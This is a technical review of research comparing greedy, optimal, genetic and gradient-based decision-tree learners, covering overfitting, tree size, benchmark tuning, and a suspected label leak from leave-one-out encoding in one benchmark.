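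With fewer than 1,000 training cases, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's. With more, both learners reached 100% test accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves where eight suffice. Both found about the same share of the true splits, so CART's extra leaves came from splits that are not in the true tree. More data reduced these false discoveries for the optimal learner.

When van der Linden and colleagues limited CART's depth, its accuracy stalled at about 98%, however many cases they added. This happened even with a limit of four levels, one more than the true tree has. If a greedy learner chooses a poor root split because of the pattern itself rather than sampling error, it will choose the same split with ten times as much data and need extra levels to correct for it.

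These findings contradict Costa and Pedreira's 2023 hypothesis, based on Murthy and Salzberg's work, that the difference between greedy and optimal trees shrinks with more data. The difference in accuracy can disappear if CART can grow trees of any size, but the difference in size remains.

Additional features also made CART's trees larger. As the number of features rose from two to eight, CART added more false splits and its accuracy fell, while the optimal learner's accuracy stayed the same. Murthy and Salzberg had found a milder effect with 16-leaf true trees, where going from two features to 12 increased the greedy trees from 20.7 leaves to 25.4 and lowered their accuracy from 98.7% to 97.9%.

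The labels may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Murthy and Salzberg's maps used several classes, about five for a tree with 64 leaves, which gives an impurity measure many differences in class proportions to detect. Van der Linden and colleagues alternated two classes, so the two leaves below a split always had different labels. These opposite labels tend to cancel out when a learner evaluates a split higher up, as they do completely in the XOR example, so the second design is harder for greedy learners. It also places every true threshold among the ten per feature that both learners may use, which makes a perfect tree possible, whereas this isn't guaranteed with real data.

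Van der Linden and colleagues added noise to the training data, but not the test data, by randomly shifting feature values or reversing up to half the labels. At every level of feature noise, the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate than CART's, with or without a depth limit. They were also more accurate at every level of label noise. With many reversed labels, unrestricted CART did worst and grew much larger trees, even with a pruning penalty tuned by cross-validation. Choosing the heaviest penalty whose validation error was close to the best made the trees much smaller, but reduced accuracy in settings where CART had not been overfitting.

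Another set of experiments used a slanted boundary, where the true rule compared a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Axis-aligned trees approximate such a boundary with a staircase, and more leaves make the steps finer. With little noise, unrestricted CART was more accurate than the depth-limited optimal trees. With more data, CART grew much larger trees for only a small gain in accuracy. When both methods had the same depth limit, the optimal trees were always better. CART's advantage therefore came from having more leaves rather than better splits, and it shrank as noise increased.

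### Whether a thorough search overfits

If ten classifiers each guess the labels of 100 cases by coin toss, the best of them will be right about 58% of the time on average. With 1,000 classifiers, the best will be right about 66% of the time, but it will still do no better than chance on new cases. Similarly, a learner that examines more trees has more chances to choose one that fits the training data only by luck.

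Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that a more extensive search led to lower accuracy on new cases for many of the real data sets they tried. They saw this as a warning about methods that give the same result as an exhaustive search, such as branch and bound. They proposed starting with a greedy search and widening it step by step until a stopping rule applied. This was often more accurate than either a greedy search or a moderately extensive one.

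Their experiments concerned classification rules, but others raised the same worry about trees. Thomas Dietterich argued in 1995 that optimal trees are prone to overfitting, and van der Linden and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 and 2024 that express similar concerns. Murthy and Salzberg reported in *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction* (1995) that lookahead did not improve accuracy over greedy splitting and sometimes produced trees that were larger and less accurate.

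Some early evidence also supported the other side. *The BBG Rule Induction Algorithm* (Van Horn and Martinez, 1993) combined greedy search with branch and bound to learn lists of rules. On 1,050 artificial data sets, its method did much better than C4.5 where the true pattern was a set of rules, and at least as well where it was a tree.

Van der Linden and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about greedy and optimal trees to tuning. Critics had often tuned the size of the greedy trees but not of the optimal trees they were compared with. An optimal learner allowed 16 leaves will use them to fit as many training cases as possible, including mislabelled ones. A greedy learner with the same limit uses its leaves less efficiently, so it fits the noise less closely.

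In their own experiments on small samples from large real data sets, untuned optimal trees were less accurate on test data than CART trees with the same depth limit. Once cross-validation set the number of splits, the optimal trees were more accurate. Tuned optimal trees were also more accurate than CART trees on the noisy artificial data.

Other studies avoided overfitting by using information that is unavailable in practice. When Bertsimas and Dunn tested their optimal learner on artificial data in 2017, they set its maximum depth to the true tree's depth, which a real user would have to estimate.

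For trees up to about depth five, the concern with thorough search is therefore how to choose the size limit, which is also a concern for greedy learners. This does not refute Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, who studied other models. Their result and the one for untuned trees are both consistent with thorough search being harmful when nothing else limits it.

### Whether smaller trees predict better

All these experiments compare learners, so the trees differ in both size and how they were learned. Testing the effect of size alone requires trees that fit the training data equally well. Many researchers expected the smaller of these trees to predict better, in line with *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

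Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, used a parallel computer to build every tree that classified all the training cases correctly. In their main example, cases have five yes/no features (A, B, X, Y and Z). A case is positive if A and B are both "yes" or if X, Y and Z are all "yes". The smallest tree that expresses this rule has eight splits. In each of 100 trials, they trained on 20 of the 32 possible cases and tested on the other 12.

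Average error rose with each added split from seven to 16, as Occam's razor suggests. But trees with five splits were more accurate on average than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. These drops in error also appeared after Murphy and Pazzani removed all unrepresentative training sets.

Part of the explanation is that no tree with fewer than eight splits can classify all 32 cases correctly. If such a tree fits every training case, it must make all its errors on the unseen ones. When Murphy and Pazzani trained on 31 cases and tested on the remaining one, every tree with fewer than eight splits got that case wrong.

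This does not mean that a user should prefer larger trees. In 1,000 further trials, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the more accurate one. But the best choice depended on the size of the smallest tree that fit:

- If it had five splits, it was a better bet than a tree of any larger size.
- If it had six, a random tree with eight splits was more accurate 56% of the time and less accurate only 23% of the time.

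For two simpler patterns, "A" and "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. Results on two small real data sets were mixed. Error rose steadily with tree size on one about landing the space shuttle, but the smallest trees were not always the best on one about contact lenses. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) reports that Murphy's follow-up work in 1995 confirmed that a preference for small trees helps when the true pattern is simple and a preference for large ones helps when it is complex. Applying such a rule requires already knowing roughly how complex the true pattern is.

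Murphy and Pazzani still recommend preferring simpler trees when nothing is known about the pattern. So many complicated trees fit the data that choosing one blindly is unlikely to work. In the main example, an average of 377 trees with eight splits fit the training data, and about 18 of them classified every unseen case correctly. With 13 splits, about 5,069 trees fit the training data and 67 classified every unseen case correctly.

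The experiment listed every tree, so it had to be tiny, with only a few features and no numeric ones. It also used neither noisy data nor pruning. On noisy data, a tree that fits every training case also fits the wrong labels, so the results are little help in choosing between a small tree with some training errors and a large one with none.

### Enlarging trees without changing their fit

Webb enlarged C4.5 trees without changing any of their predictions on the training data. If simplicity itself improved accuracy, the larger trees should usually have been less accurate on new cases.

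The method looks for parts of a leaf that contain no training cases. In Webb's example, C4.5 makes one split on feature A and predicts "positive" wherever A is at most 5, because all three training cases there are positive. All three also have low values of B. The tree therefore predicts "positive" for a new case with a low A and a high B, although no training case has that combination. The five training cases with B above 5 all have A above 5, and all five are negative.

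The method compares the strength of the evidence using the *Laplace estimate*, (P + 1) / (T + 2), where P of T cases belong to the class in question. Three out of three gives 4/5, or 0.80, and five out of five gives 6/7, or about 0.86. The method therefore adds a split on B and labels the empty corner "negative".

Webb tested this on 13 real data sets, splitting each into training and test cases in 100 ways. He enlarged both pruned and unpruned trees, typically by about half, for a total of 26 comparisons. The larger trees were significantly more accurate in 15 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. Both losses were on a thyroid data set, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%. The gains were also small, at most 1.6 percentage points.

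It would be easy to conclude that larger trees predict better, but Webb's figures for pruning point the other way. Pruning made the trees smaller and raised their average accuracy on nine of the 13 data sets. Three of them show both effects:

| Data set | Unpruned | Pruned | Pruned, then enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | 82.2%, 118 nodes | 84.1%, 51 nodes | 84.6%, 78 nodes |
| Cleveland heart disease | 72.8%, 67 nodes | 74.1%, 45 nodes | 74.8%, 68 nodes |
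| Pima diabetes | 70.2%, 165 nodes | 72.2%, 112 nodes | 72.8%, 164 nodes |

On the Pima data, the unpruned trees and the pruned and enlarged ones are nearly the same size, but their accuracy differs by 2.6 points. Accuracy depends on which splits a tree contains. Pruning removes splits that have little support in the data, and Webb's method adds splits supported by cases elsewhere in the tree. In later work that Webb describes in *occams razor in machine learning*, combining the two gave the best overall accuracy.

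The experiment refutes the general claim that the simpler of two trees with identical training predictions will usually predict better. It tests only one way of adding splits to trees from one greedy learner, so it does not show how large a tree should be. Webb also accepts that users often have good practical reasons to choose a simple tree, which is easier to understand, communicate and use. On the Cleveland data, the enlarged tree had about 24 more nodes and was 0.7 points more accurate.

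## Benchmarks of greedy and optimal trees on real data

In 2017, Bertsimas and Dunn reported that their optimal trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than CART's trees on new cases. In 2021, Zharmagambetov and colleagues reused some of Bertsimas and Dunn's scores in their own comparison, found that CART often did better than optimal trees, and questioned whether trees with such results should be called "optimal". Van der Linden and colleagues compared the setups of these and other studies and attributed the conflict mainly to how large each group let CART's trees grow.

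### How the same trees could win and lose

Bertsimas and Dunn compared CART with optimal trees under the same depth limit, which was never more than four. The optimal trees had their largest lead at depth two. The researchers suspected that the lead was smaller at depths three and four because their solver ran out of time before it found the best tree. When they raised CART's depth limit to ten, it did only negligibly better than the optimal trees of depth four.

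Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to depth 30. For Bertsimas and Dunn's optimal trees, they used the published scores, which only cover trees up to depth four. They ran GOSDT themselves, but with such a high size penalty that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set, and on most data sets GOSDT reached the two-hour time limit. The most accurate method was TAO, which starts with a complete tree and repeatedly improves its nodes. Its trees could also grow to depth 30.

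The first comparison shows which learner makes better use of a few splits. The second shows that a large greedy tree can be more accurate than a small optimal one, but this is weak evidence of how well each learner searches for a tree.

Nijssen and Fromont had already found the same reversal within a single 2007 paper, which compared DL8, the first dynamic-programming method, with a version of the greedy learner C4.5 on 20 data sets. When both learners used the same simplified features and the same minimum number of cases per leaf, DL8 was significantly more accurate on nine data sets and less accurate on one. When C4.5 could use the original features without that minimum, it was more accurate on most of the data sets.

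Poor tuning also caused confusion. In 2024, Sullivan and colleagues based their conclusion that one optimal learner overfits and another underfits on each learner's scores at each setting, averaged over all data sets, instead of tuning the setting for each data set. A learner that depends on its size limit scores badly in such an average, because no single limit suits every data set.

### The comparison on 109 data sets

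Van der Linden and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 109 data sets from OpenML, a public collection. Every data set had two classes, between 250 and 100,000 cases, and at most 50 features, no more than eight of them numeric. They learned the optimal trees with STreeD and chose the number of splits by five-fold cross-validation. They trained CART on the same yes/no features and chose its pruning penalty by cross-validation.

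With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases than the greedy trees by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART trees without a depth limit had the highest average accuracy, but they were only marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five and were five times as large.

To check whether the leads were due to chance, van der Linden and colleagues ranked the learners on each data set and averaged the ranks. Two learners differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a critical distance, which depends on the number of learners and data sets. The leads at all three depths were significant.

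These averages include some artificial problems whose rules depend on combinations of features, and greedy learners do especially badly on those. Zou and colleagues measured how far CART's training accuracy fell short of the optimum at depth four. The shortfall was 16.3% on the first of the Monk's problems, an artificial set where the label depends partly on whether two features match, compared with 4.0% on records of blood donors and 2.4% on mammograms. The artificial problems probably raise the average lead, so a user with ordinary medical or financial records may gain less than 1.7 points.

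Zou and colleagues found leads of a similar size on other data, with the original numeric features and sometimes more than two classes. On 42 small data sets, the test accuracy of optimal trees was 80.5% at depth two and 82.6% at depth three, against 79.0% and 81.4% for CART. They also tuned the size penalty of their moving-horizon method and of CART on 25 data sets with at least 500 cases each:

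| Depth limit | CART | Moving-horizon method | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.07% | 81.34% | 1.27 |
| 3 | 82.57% | 83.92% | 1.35 |
| 4 | 84.43% | 85.40% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 85.42% | 86.31% | 0.89 |

Only the depth-two trees are provably optimal. On these data, however, the thorough search at depth four matched the accuracy of CART at depth five, with one fewer question on the longest path.

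### Comparing whole curves

The result of comparing greedy and optimal trees at a single depth limit depends on the limit chosen. At a low limit, the optimal learner is clearly more accurate, while at a high limit both learners reach the best accuracy that a single tree can achieve on the data. The limit at which they become equally accurate differs between data sets. Each tree's accuracy could instead be reduced by a penalty for size, but the choice of penalty would be arbitrary.

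Van der Linden and colleagues therefore average the error over a range of sizes. They call this measure the *area under the size-error curve*. For sizes from one leaf to s leaves, they calculate it in four steps:

1. Learn trees with s different size settings and record the number of leaves and the test accuracy of each. If several trees have the same number of leaves, average their accuracies.
2. Fill in missing sizes by drawing a straight line between the nearest smaller and larger trees. Beyond the largest tree, carry its accuracy forward.
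3. If a larger tree is less accurate than a smaller one, use the smaller tree's accuracy for both sizes.
4. Convert the accuracies to errors and average them over all s sizes.

Suppose a greedy learner produces trees with one, two, four, five and six leaves, and an optimal learner produces trees with one to four leaves. With s = 6, their invented scores might give this result:

| Leaves | Greedy: accuracy | Greedy: error counted | Optimal: accuracy | Optimal: error counted |
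|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | no tree | 27% | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 74% | 24% | no tree | 20% |
| 6 | 80% | 20% | no tree | 20% |
| Average | | 27.5% | | 25.0% |

The greedy learner's missing tree with three leaves is assigned an accuracy of 73%, halfway between 70% and 76%. Its tree with five leaves is less accurate than the one with four, so the error at five leaves stays at 24%. Both learners end at 80% accuracy, so their best trees tie. The 2.5-point difference comes from intermediate sizes, where the optimal learner needs fewer leaves for the same accuracy.

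Van der Linden and colleagues calculated this area on the 109 data sets for trees with one to 16 leaves, this time with no depth limit on CART. The optimal learner still had a significantly smaller area, which supports the claim that it offers a better trade-off between accuracy and size.

The measure has some weaknesses. Step 3 inflates every learner's score, because it picks the better tree by test accuracy, which a user would not know in advance. The average also gives a two-leaf tree as much weight as a 16-leaf one, although few people would use a two-leaf tree if a slightly larger one were much more accurate.

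### What more data changed

Van der Linden and colleagues also trained on growing samples from three large data sets: Electricity (38,474 cases), Covertype (566,602) and Higgs (940,160). The optimal trees had at most three levels. They ran CART both with and without that limit.

On the Electricity dataset, with 10,000 training cases, the optimal tree and unlimited CART had roughly the same accuracy. The optimal tree had eight leaves, while CART's had more than 100.

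With more data, CART without a depth limit kept getting more accurate, and its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. CART limited to three levels eventually stopped improving, as depth-limited CART had on the artificial data. The tuned optimal trees were more accurate than three-level CART at every sample size. But eight leaves limit the patterns a tree can represent. With hundreds of thousands of cases, a user who insists on a very small tree may therefore have to accept lower accuracy, whichever learner builds it.

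How much accuracy depends on the data, as the results of Zou and colleagues at depths four and eight show:

| Data set | Cases | Classes | CART, depth 4 | Moving-horizon, depth 4 | CART, depth 8 | Moving-horizon, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Htru (pulsars) | 17,898 | 2 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Susy (particle physics) | 5,000,000 | 2 | 76.6% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Eeg (brain waves) | 14,980 | 2 | 69.3% | 72.8% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
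| Avila (handwriting) | 10,430 | 12 | 56.6% | 60.8% | 74.9% | 91.5% |

On the pulsar data, a greedy tree with at most 16 leaves performs as well as any larger tree. On Avila, where the task is to tell 12 medieval copyists apart, 16 leaves are far too few. The better search gained 17 points on Avila at depth eight, but a tree of that depth can have 256 leaves. On Susy, the deeper search gained about half a point over CART and took more than 22 hours, compared with 76 seconds for CART.

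### Where the lead shrinks or disappears

The 109-data-set comparison restricted both learners to about ten thresholds per numeric feature. To find out whether this had handicapped CART, van der Linden and colleagues repeated it with the original numeric features, using ConTree as the optimal learner. ConTree finished 92 of the data sets within 24 hours each. It led CART by 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four, almost the same as before, but neither difference was significant in the rank test. The 17 data sets it did not finish all had more than 8,000 cases, so the result applies mainly to small data sets.

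An optimal learner can lose most of its lead over CART if its thresholds are fixed in advance while CART can use the original features. On the 42 small data sets of Zou and colleagues, DL8.5 found optimal trees of depth three after the features were converted to yes/no form. The trees' test accuracy was 81.7%, only 0.3 points above CART's.

The optimal trees' lead over CART is also smaller on balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. Van der Linden and colleagues trained both learners for this measure and found the optimal trees significantly better at depth three. At depth four, the optimal trees led by 0.8 points, which was not significant. At depth five, their average was 0.9 points higher, but CART had the better average rank.

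A few large wins for the optimal trees can produce that last result. If CART is ahead by one point on two data sets and behind by five on a third, CART wins on most data sets, but the optimal trees lead by one point on average. On a single data set, CART is therefore slightly more likely to be the better choice, but choosing it risks a larger loss.

A more thorough search can also overfit if the tree's complexity is not limited. On 51 small data sets at depth eight, without tuning, the moving-horizon method of Zou and colleagues had higher training accuracy than CART (98.6% against 96.7%) but lower test accuracy (84.1% against 85.2%).

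Finally, an optimal learner that runs out of time does not return an optimal tree. Kiossou and colleagues gave several learners ten minutes on each of 16 data sets. The average test accuracies were:

| Learner | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5 (greedy) | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| ConTree, stopped after ten minutes | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| CA-ConTree, stopped after ten minutes | 90.3% | 91.0% |

The worst case was a data set about dried beans, where the interrupted ConTree search at depth six returned a tree with 58% accuracy, while C4.5 reached 90%. CA-ConTree, which tries the most promising splits first, reached 91%. When a benchmark lets an exact search time out, as the 2021 benchmark did with GOSDT, its results therefore reflect the order of the search more than the performance of optimal trees.

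### Which score an optimal learner should optimize

CART uses Gini impurity because error counts give a greedy learner too little guidance. Some researchers have argued that optimal learners should also minimize Gini impurity or a similar measure. Van der Linden and colleagues tested this by running greedy and optimal learners with the same set of objectives at depth four.

Gini impurity, entropy and other strictly concave measures led to significantly better test accuracy than counting errors for CART, but significantly worse test accuracy for the optimal learner.

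A small example shows how Gini impurity can mislead a learner that compares complete trees. Suppose there are 100 cases, half of them positive, and two possible trees with two leaves each:

| Tree | First leaf | Second leaf | Errors | Average Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 negative, 10 positive | 10 negative, 40 positive | 20 | 0.320 |
| B | 28 negative, 0 positive | 22 negative, 50 positive | 22 | 0.306 |

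Gini impurity favours tree B because its first leaf is pure. This might be an advantage if the tree could still grow, since only the second leaf would need further splits. But in a finished tree, a leaf's purity does not matter as long as its majority class stays the same, so tree A is better.

One alternative did about as well as plain error counts. It applies the Laplace estimate to errors, so a leaf with n cases and m errors has an estimated error rate of (m + 1) / (n + 2). Multiplying this rate by n gives an estimated error count, which exceeds the actual count by up to one for a nearly pure leaf and by almost nothing for an evenly mixed one. The estimate therefore works like a mild size penalty.

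Van der Linden and colleagues also compared five ways to tune an optimal learner, with a maximum depth of five and ten candidate settings for each. They tuned the depth, the number of splits, the penalty per leaf, the minimum number of cases per leaf, or a smoothing constant in the error estimate. All five gave about the same accuracy, and all were better than no tuning. Tuning the depth was by far the fastest, but tuning either the depth or the minimum number of cases produced larger trees. Tuning the number of splits or the penalty is therefore better when the tree needs to be readable.

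### Near-optimal trees in seconds

SPLIT loses little of the advantage of an optimal tree, although it searches only the top of the tree thoroughly and fills in the rest greedily during that search. Babbar and colleagues tested it on nine data sets of 2,643 to 581,012 cases, on subjects including credit records, repeat offending and bicycle rentals. They limited the depth to five and ran each learner with a range of size settings to compare test loss at similar numbers of leaves.

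SPLIT and its faster variant LicketySPLIT consistently had some of the best combinations of test loss and size. Their test loss, which included the penalty for leaves, was about the same as GOSDT's. On the bicycle data, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds for the larger trees, SPLIT about ten, and LicketySPLIT about one. With a very high penalty for leaves, SPLIT could be slower than GOSDT, but every method then finished in about a second.

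Babbar and colleagues explain this by looking at lists of near-optimal trees. In these trees, the share of splits that a greedy learner would also have chosen generally rises from the root towards the leaves, so most of the loss from greedy learning occurs near the root.

The evidence against CART is weaker than the evidence about speed. Babbar and colleagues controlled the size of CART's trees only by varying the minimum number of cases per leaf. They didn't use its pruning penalty, so a well-pruned CART might have come closer. They also preselected the thresholds for SPLIT by training an ensemble of small trees and keeping the thresholds it used. On samples of 2,000 cases from four of the data sets, using every possible threshold instead increased the number of yes/no features from 40 to 60 to between 3,000 and 5,000, but hardly changed the training loss.

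For a user who wants a tree of depth five, SPLIT removes much of the practical reason to settle for a greedy one.

### What a single tree gives up to other models

*Random forests* and *boosted trees* combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the cases, considers only some of the features at each split, and takes a vote among the trees. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Voting helps because different trees make different mistakes. If three trees are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. Real trees make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

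In January 2026, Billa et al. compared 16 readable models on 216 data sets. They left out random forests and boosted ensembles of full trees, so their results do not measure the gap to the most accurate models. They cite a 2021 study by Scholz and Wimmer on artificial data, in which small ensembles of different models generally predicted best and single trees were rarely the strongest. None of the benchmarks described here establishes how many points a small optimal tree loses to a well-tuned forest on ordinary data.

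Among the other readable models, the strongest competitor was the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which uses boosting to learn a separate curve for each feature and can add terms for pairs of features. Its prediction is the sum of these terms, and each curve can be read as a chart. Billa et al. tuned every model and capped the depth of greedy trees at six, because deeper trees would be hard to interpret.

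On the 79 data sets with two classes, EBM had a slight lead. The F1 scores of greedy trees, GOSDT's trees, logistic regression and most other models overlapped heavily. Greedy trees scored slightly higher than GOSDT's, which seems to contradict the 109-data-set comparison, but they were much larger, so the comparison is again between trees of different sizes. GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train.

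The other 137 data sets were for *regression*, which means predicting a number, such as a price. The models differed clearly on these: EBM was best, followed by a group that included *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula. Greedy trees and the linear models were in the lowest group.

A regression tree predicts the average value of the training cases in each leaf, so it approximates a smooth trend with steps. Suppose the target is the sum of five independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A tree that splits each feature once at its midpoint has 32 leaves and explains only 75% of the variance, while a linear model with five weights explains all of it. Steps reduce accuracy less in classification, because a case only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary.

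This fits the pattern that Billa et al. found across regression data sets. Trees did relatively badly when the relationship was close to linear, and their scores fell when there were many features for the number of cases. They did better than linear models when the relationship was strongly curved. When one feature was closely correlated with the target, all models, including small trees, did about equally well. Trees also did worse relative to other models when the test cases had values outside the range of the training cases, because a tree predicts an average of training values, which can never fall outside that range.

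For classification, Billa et al. found that the number of cases, the number of features, class balance and class overlap did not reliably predict which model would perform best. The only visible pattern was that when a single feature separated the classes well, logistic regression did better relative to other models and greedy trees did worse. A user therefore has to compare a small tree with EBM and logistic regression on their own data. On many two-class problems, the tree will be about as accurate as the other two.

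## Benchmarks that add genetic and gradient-based trees

The benchmarks so far mainly compared greedy and optimal trees. Marton and colleagues compared all four families in one experiment when they tested GradTree, their gradient-based learner. They found that GradTree was the most accurate on two-class problems and CART on problems with more classes. Both results depend on how they prepared the data and how large they let each tree grow, and their published scores are detailed enough to check this.

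### Scores on 36 data sets

Of the 36 data sets, 22 have two classes and 14 have more. Most come from the public UCI repository. The smallest covers 101 animals and the largest 45,211 bank customers. Marton and colleagues trained on 80% of each data set, tested on the rest, and averaged the macro F1 over ten trials. They compared GradTree with CART, GeneticTree, the optimal learner DL8.5, and DNDT, the gradient-based method that divides the feature space into a grid.

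| Learner | Mean F1, two classes | Data sets where best | Mean F1, more classes | Data sets where best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradTree | 0.771 | 13 | 0.699 | 5 |
| CART | 0.755 | 6 | 0.722 | 8 |
| DL8.5 | 0.723 | 0 | 0.634 (13 sets) | 0 |
| GeneticTree | 0.671 | 2 | 0.546 | 0 |
| DNDT | 0.764 (9 sets) | 1 | 0.522 (7 sets) | 1 |

DNDT's averages cover only the data sets with at most 12 features. On the same nine two-class sets, GradTree averaged 0.798 and CART 0.777. DL8.5 is missing one result because it found no tree within an hour for a data set on gene sequences.

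GradTree took some of its 13 first places by very small margins, leading CART by 0.001 on mushrooms and by 0.003 on German credit applications. Compared with CART alone, it scored higher on 14 of the two-class data sets and lower on eight. If the two learners were equally good, GradTree would win at least 14 of 22 about 14% of the time. On the data sets with more than two classes, it won five and lost nine, so the overall count is 19 to 17.

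GradTree's best-known win is on the Echocardiogram data, where it scored 0.658 against CART's 0.555. The data set has 132 patients, so each test set had about 26, with about five in the smaller class. The standard deviation over the ten trials was 0.11 for both learners, which is as large as the difference between their scores.

### How large the trees were

The published sizes count all nodes. Marton and colleagues do not spell this out, but they list exactly 31 for DL8.5 on the credit card data, which is the number of nodes in a full tree of depth four. This table converts nodes to leaves with the (N + 1)/2 rule:

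| Learner | Nodes, two classes | Leaves | Nodes, more classes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticTree | 7 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| DL8.5 | 28 | 14 | 29 | 15 |
| GradTree | 54 | 28 | 86 | 44 |
| CART | 67 | 34 | 76 | 38 |
| DNDT | 887 | 871 | 907 | 891 |

The rule does not work for DNDT, whose trees are grids. Its published sizes match the number of grid cells plus two per feature. For example, four features give 16 + 8 = 24.

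On two-class data, GradTree's trees were smaller on average, but only because CART grew a few very large ones. On the credit card data, for example, CART's tree had 355 nodes and GradTree's had 93. The median tree size was 30 nodes for CART and 38 for GradTree, and CART had the smaller tree on 12 of the 22 data sets.

CART might have produced much smaller trees with better pruning. Tuning selected a pruning penalty of zero for 33 of the 36 data sets and 0.2 or 0.4 for the other three. In the software that Marton and colleagues used, a penalty of 0.2 means each extra leaf must lower the tree's average impurity by at least 0.2. Gini impurity with two classes is at most 0.5, so such a tree can have no more than three leaves. CART therefore had either no penalty or one that removed nearly all of the tree, and on those three data sets it ended with a single split.

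A single split was often enough, however:

| Data set | GeneticTree | CART | DL8.5 | GradTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0.927 (3 nodes) | 0.927 (3) | 0.925 (30) | 0.926 (41) |
| Raisins | 0.857 (4) | 0.852 (3) | 0.849 (29) | 0.840 (115) |
| Credit card | 0.685 (3) | 0.683 (355) | 0.679 (31) | 0.674 (93) |

On the credit card data, GeneticTree produced a tree with a single split and had the best score. On these three problems, the larger trees had dozens more rules but were no more accurate.

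CART was also by far the fastest, taking less than a second on every data set. The average on two-class data was 14 seconds for GeneticTree, 23 for DL8.5 and 45 for GradTree. DL8.5's times varied most, from a fraction of a second to 14 minutes for a set of satellite images. GradTree's average is for one random starting point, although Marton and colleagues trained from three. They also tried 300 combinations of settings. Even with one start and no cross-validation, that search takes about three hours per data set at GradTree's overall average of 35 seconds, compared with a few seconds for CART.

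### A small tree that overfits too much

Marton and colleagues also measured how much average F1 fell from training to test data. On two-class data, it fell by 0.051 for GradTree and 0.039 for DNDT, but by 0.183 for CART, 0.202 for DL8.5 and 0.204 for GeneticTree. On data with more than two classes, it fell by 0.174 for GradTree and by between 0.239 and 0.260 for the others. They concluded that gradient-based learners are less prone to overfitting.

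On the German credit data, GeneticTree scored 0.891 in training but 0.412 on the test data. Its trees averaged six nodes on that dataset and had only about four leaves on two-class data. The gap is strange, because trees that small can hardly memorise anything.

The data describe 1,000 applicants, 70% of them in the larger class. A single leaf that always predicts that class would get a macro F1 of 0.412, the same score as the trees. The trees were therefore no better than a single leaf at classifying new applicants, although they had clearly found some pattern in the training data.

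A more likely explanation than ordinary overfitting is that the training and test cases differed in source or form. On these data, an F1 of 0.891 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, so accuracy fell by about 21 points. If the cases had the same source and form, the counting argument for small trees implies that the gap should stay below about 12 points for a tree with four leaves, 800 training cases, and ten thresholds for each of the 20 features.

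### How an encoding can give away the label

The probable cause is *leave-one-out encoding*, which Marton and colleagues used to turn categories into numbers. It gives each training case the average label of the other training cases in its category. Suppose 100 training applicants rent their home and 30 of them are positive:

- A positive applicant gets 29/99, or 0.293, because the average leaves out that applicant's own label.
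- A negative applicant gets 30/99, or 0.303.

A split at 0.298 now separates the positive renters from the negative ones without error, even though the feature only records that they rent. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows the same effect in cross-validation, where researchers train a model on all cases but one and test it on the remaining case. On random data, a model that predicted the negative of the average training label ranked the held-out cases perfectly.

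The trick fails on new applicants. Their labels are unknown, so every new renter gets the full average of 30/100, or 0.300. This is above the threshold of 0.298, so the tree predicts "negative" for all of them. When the threshold is halfway between the two training values, the tree always assigns new cases to the larger class in their category. A tree built on this leak therefore looks excellent in training but predicts the majority class afterwards, as GeneticTree's trees did.

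This explanation is based on the scores and the description of the method, without an inspection of the code. Marton warns in his thesis that mishandled encodings of this type can leak labels, inflate scores and harm predictions for new cases. DL8.5 shows the same pattern on the German data, with 0.958 in training and 0.556 on the test data, although Marton and colleagues describe giving it the categories as yes/no features. Either the leak also reached its data or there was another problem.

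The results of tuning also look suspicious. Tuning should raise test scores on average, but CART's mean on the multiclass datasets fell from 0.738 with default settings to 0.722 after tuning, and GeneticTree's score on the horse colic dataset fell from 0.794 to 0.496. If the leak also affected the cross-validation, tuning would have favoured the settings that benefited most from it.

GradTree seems not to have relied on the leaked labels in the German data, where it scored 0.589 in training and 0.592 on the test data. This may be because it uses validation data to decide when to stop. Some of its lead over CART could therefore come from resistance to a flaw in the data rather than from a better way of finding splits.

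### Five data sets without categories

The numeric data sets offer a way to test this. Five of the two-class sets contain only measurements, so they needed no encoding of categories. They cover banknotes, raisins, rice, breast tumours and spam. They were also balanced enough that Marton and colleagues did not add artificial cases, as they did when the smaller of two classes made up less than a quarter of the data. The averages over these five are:

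| Learner | Training F1 | Test F1 | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.934 | 0.913 | 26 |
| GradTree | 0.933 | 0.912 | 40 |
| DL8.5 | 0.926 | 0.899 | 15 |
| GeneticTree | 0.896 | 0.892 | 4 |

GradTree and CART now have the same test score, and both drop by about 0.02 from training to test, so GradTree no longer appears to resist overfitting better than CART. GeneticTree has the smallest trees and almost no drop, as theory predicts for small trees. With four leaves, it scores about two points lower than CART does with 26, a loss many readers would accept for a much smaller tree.

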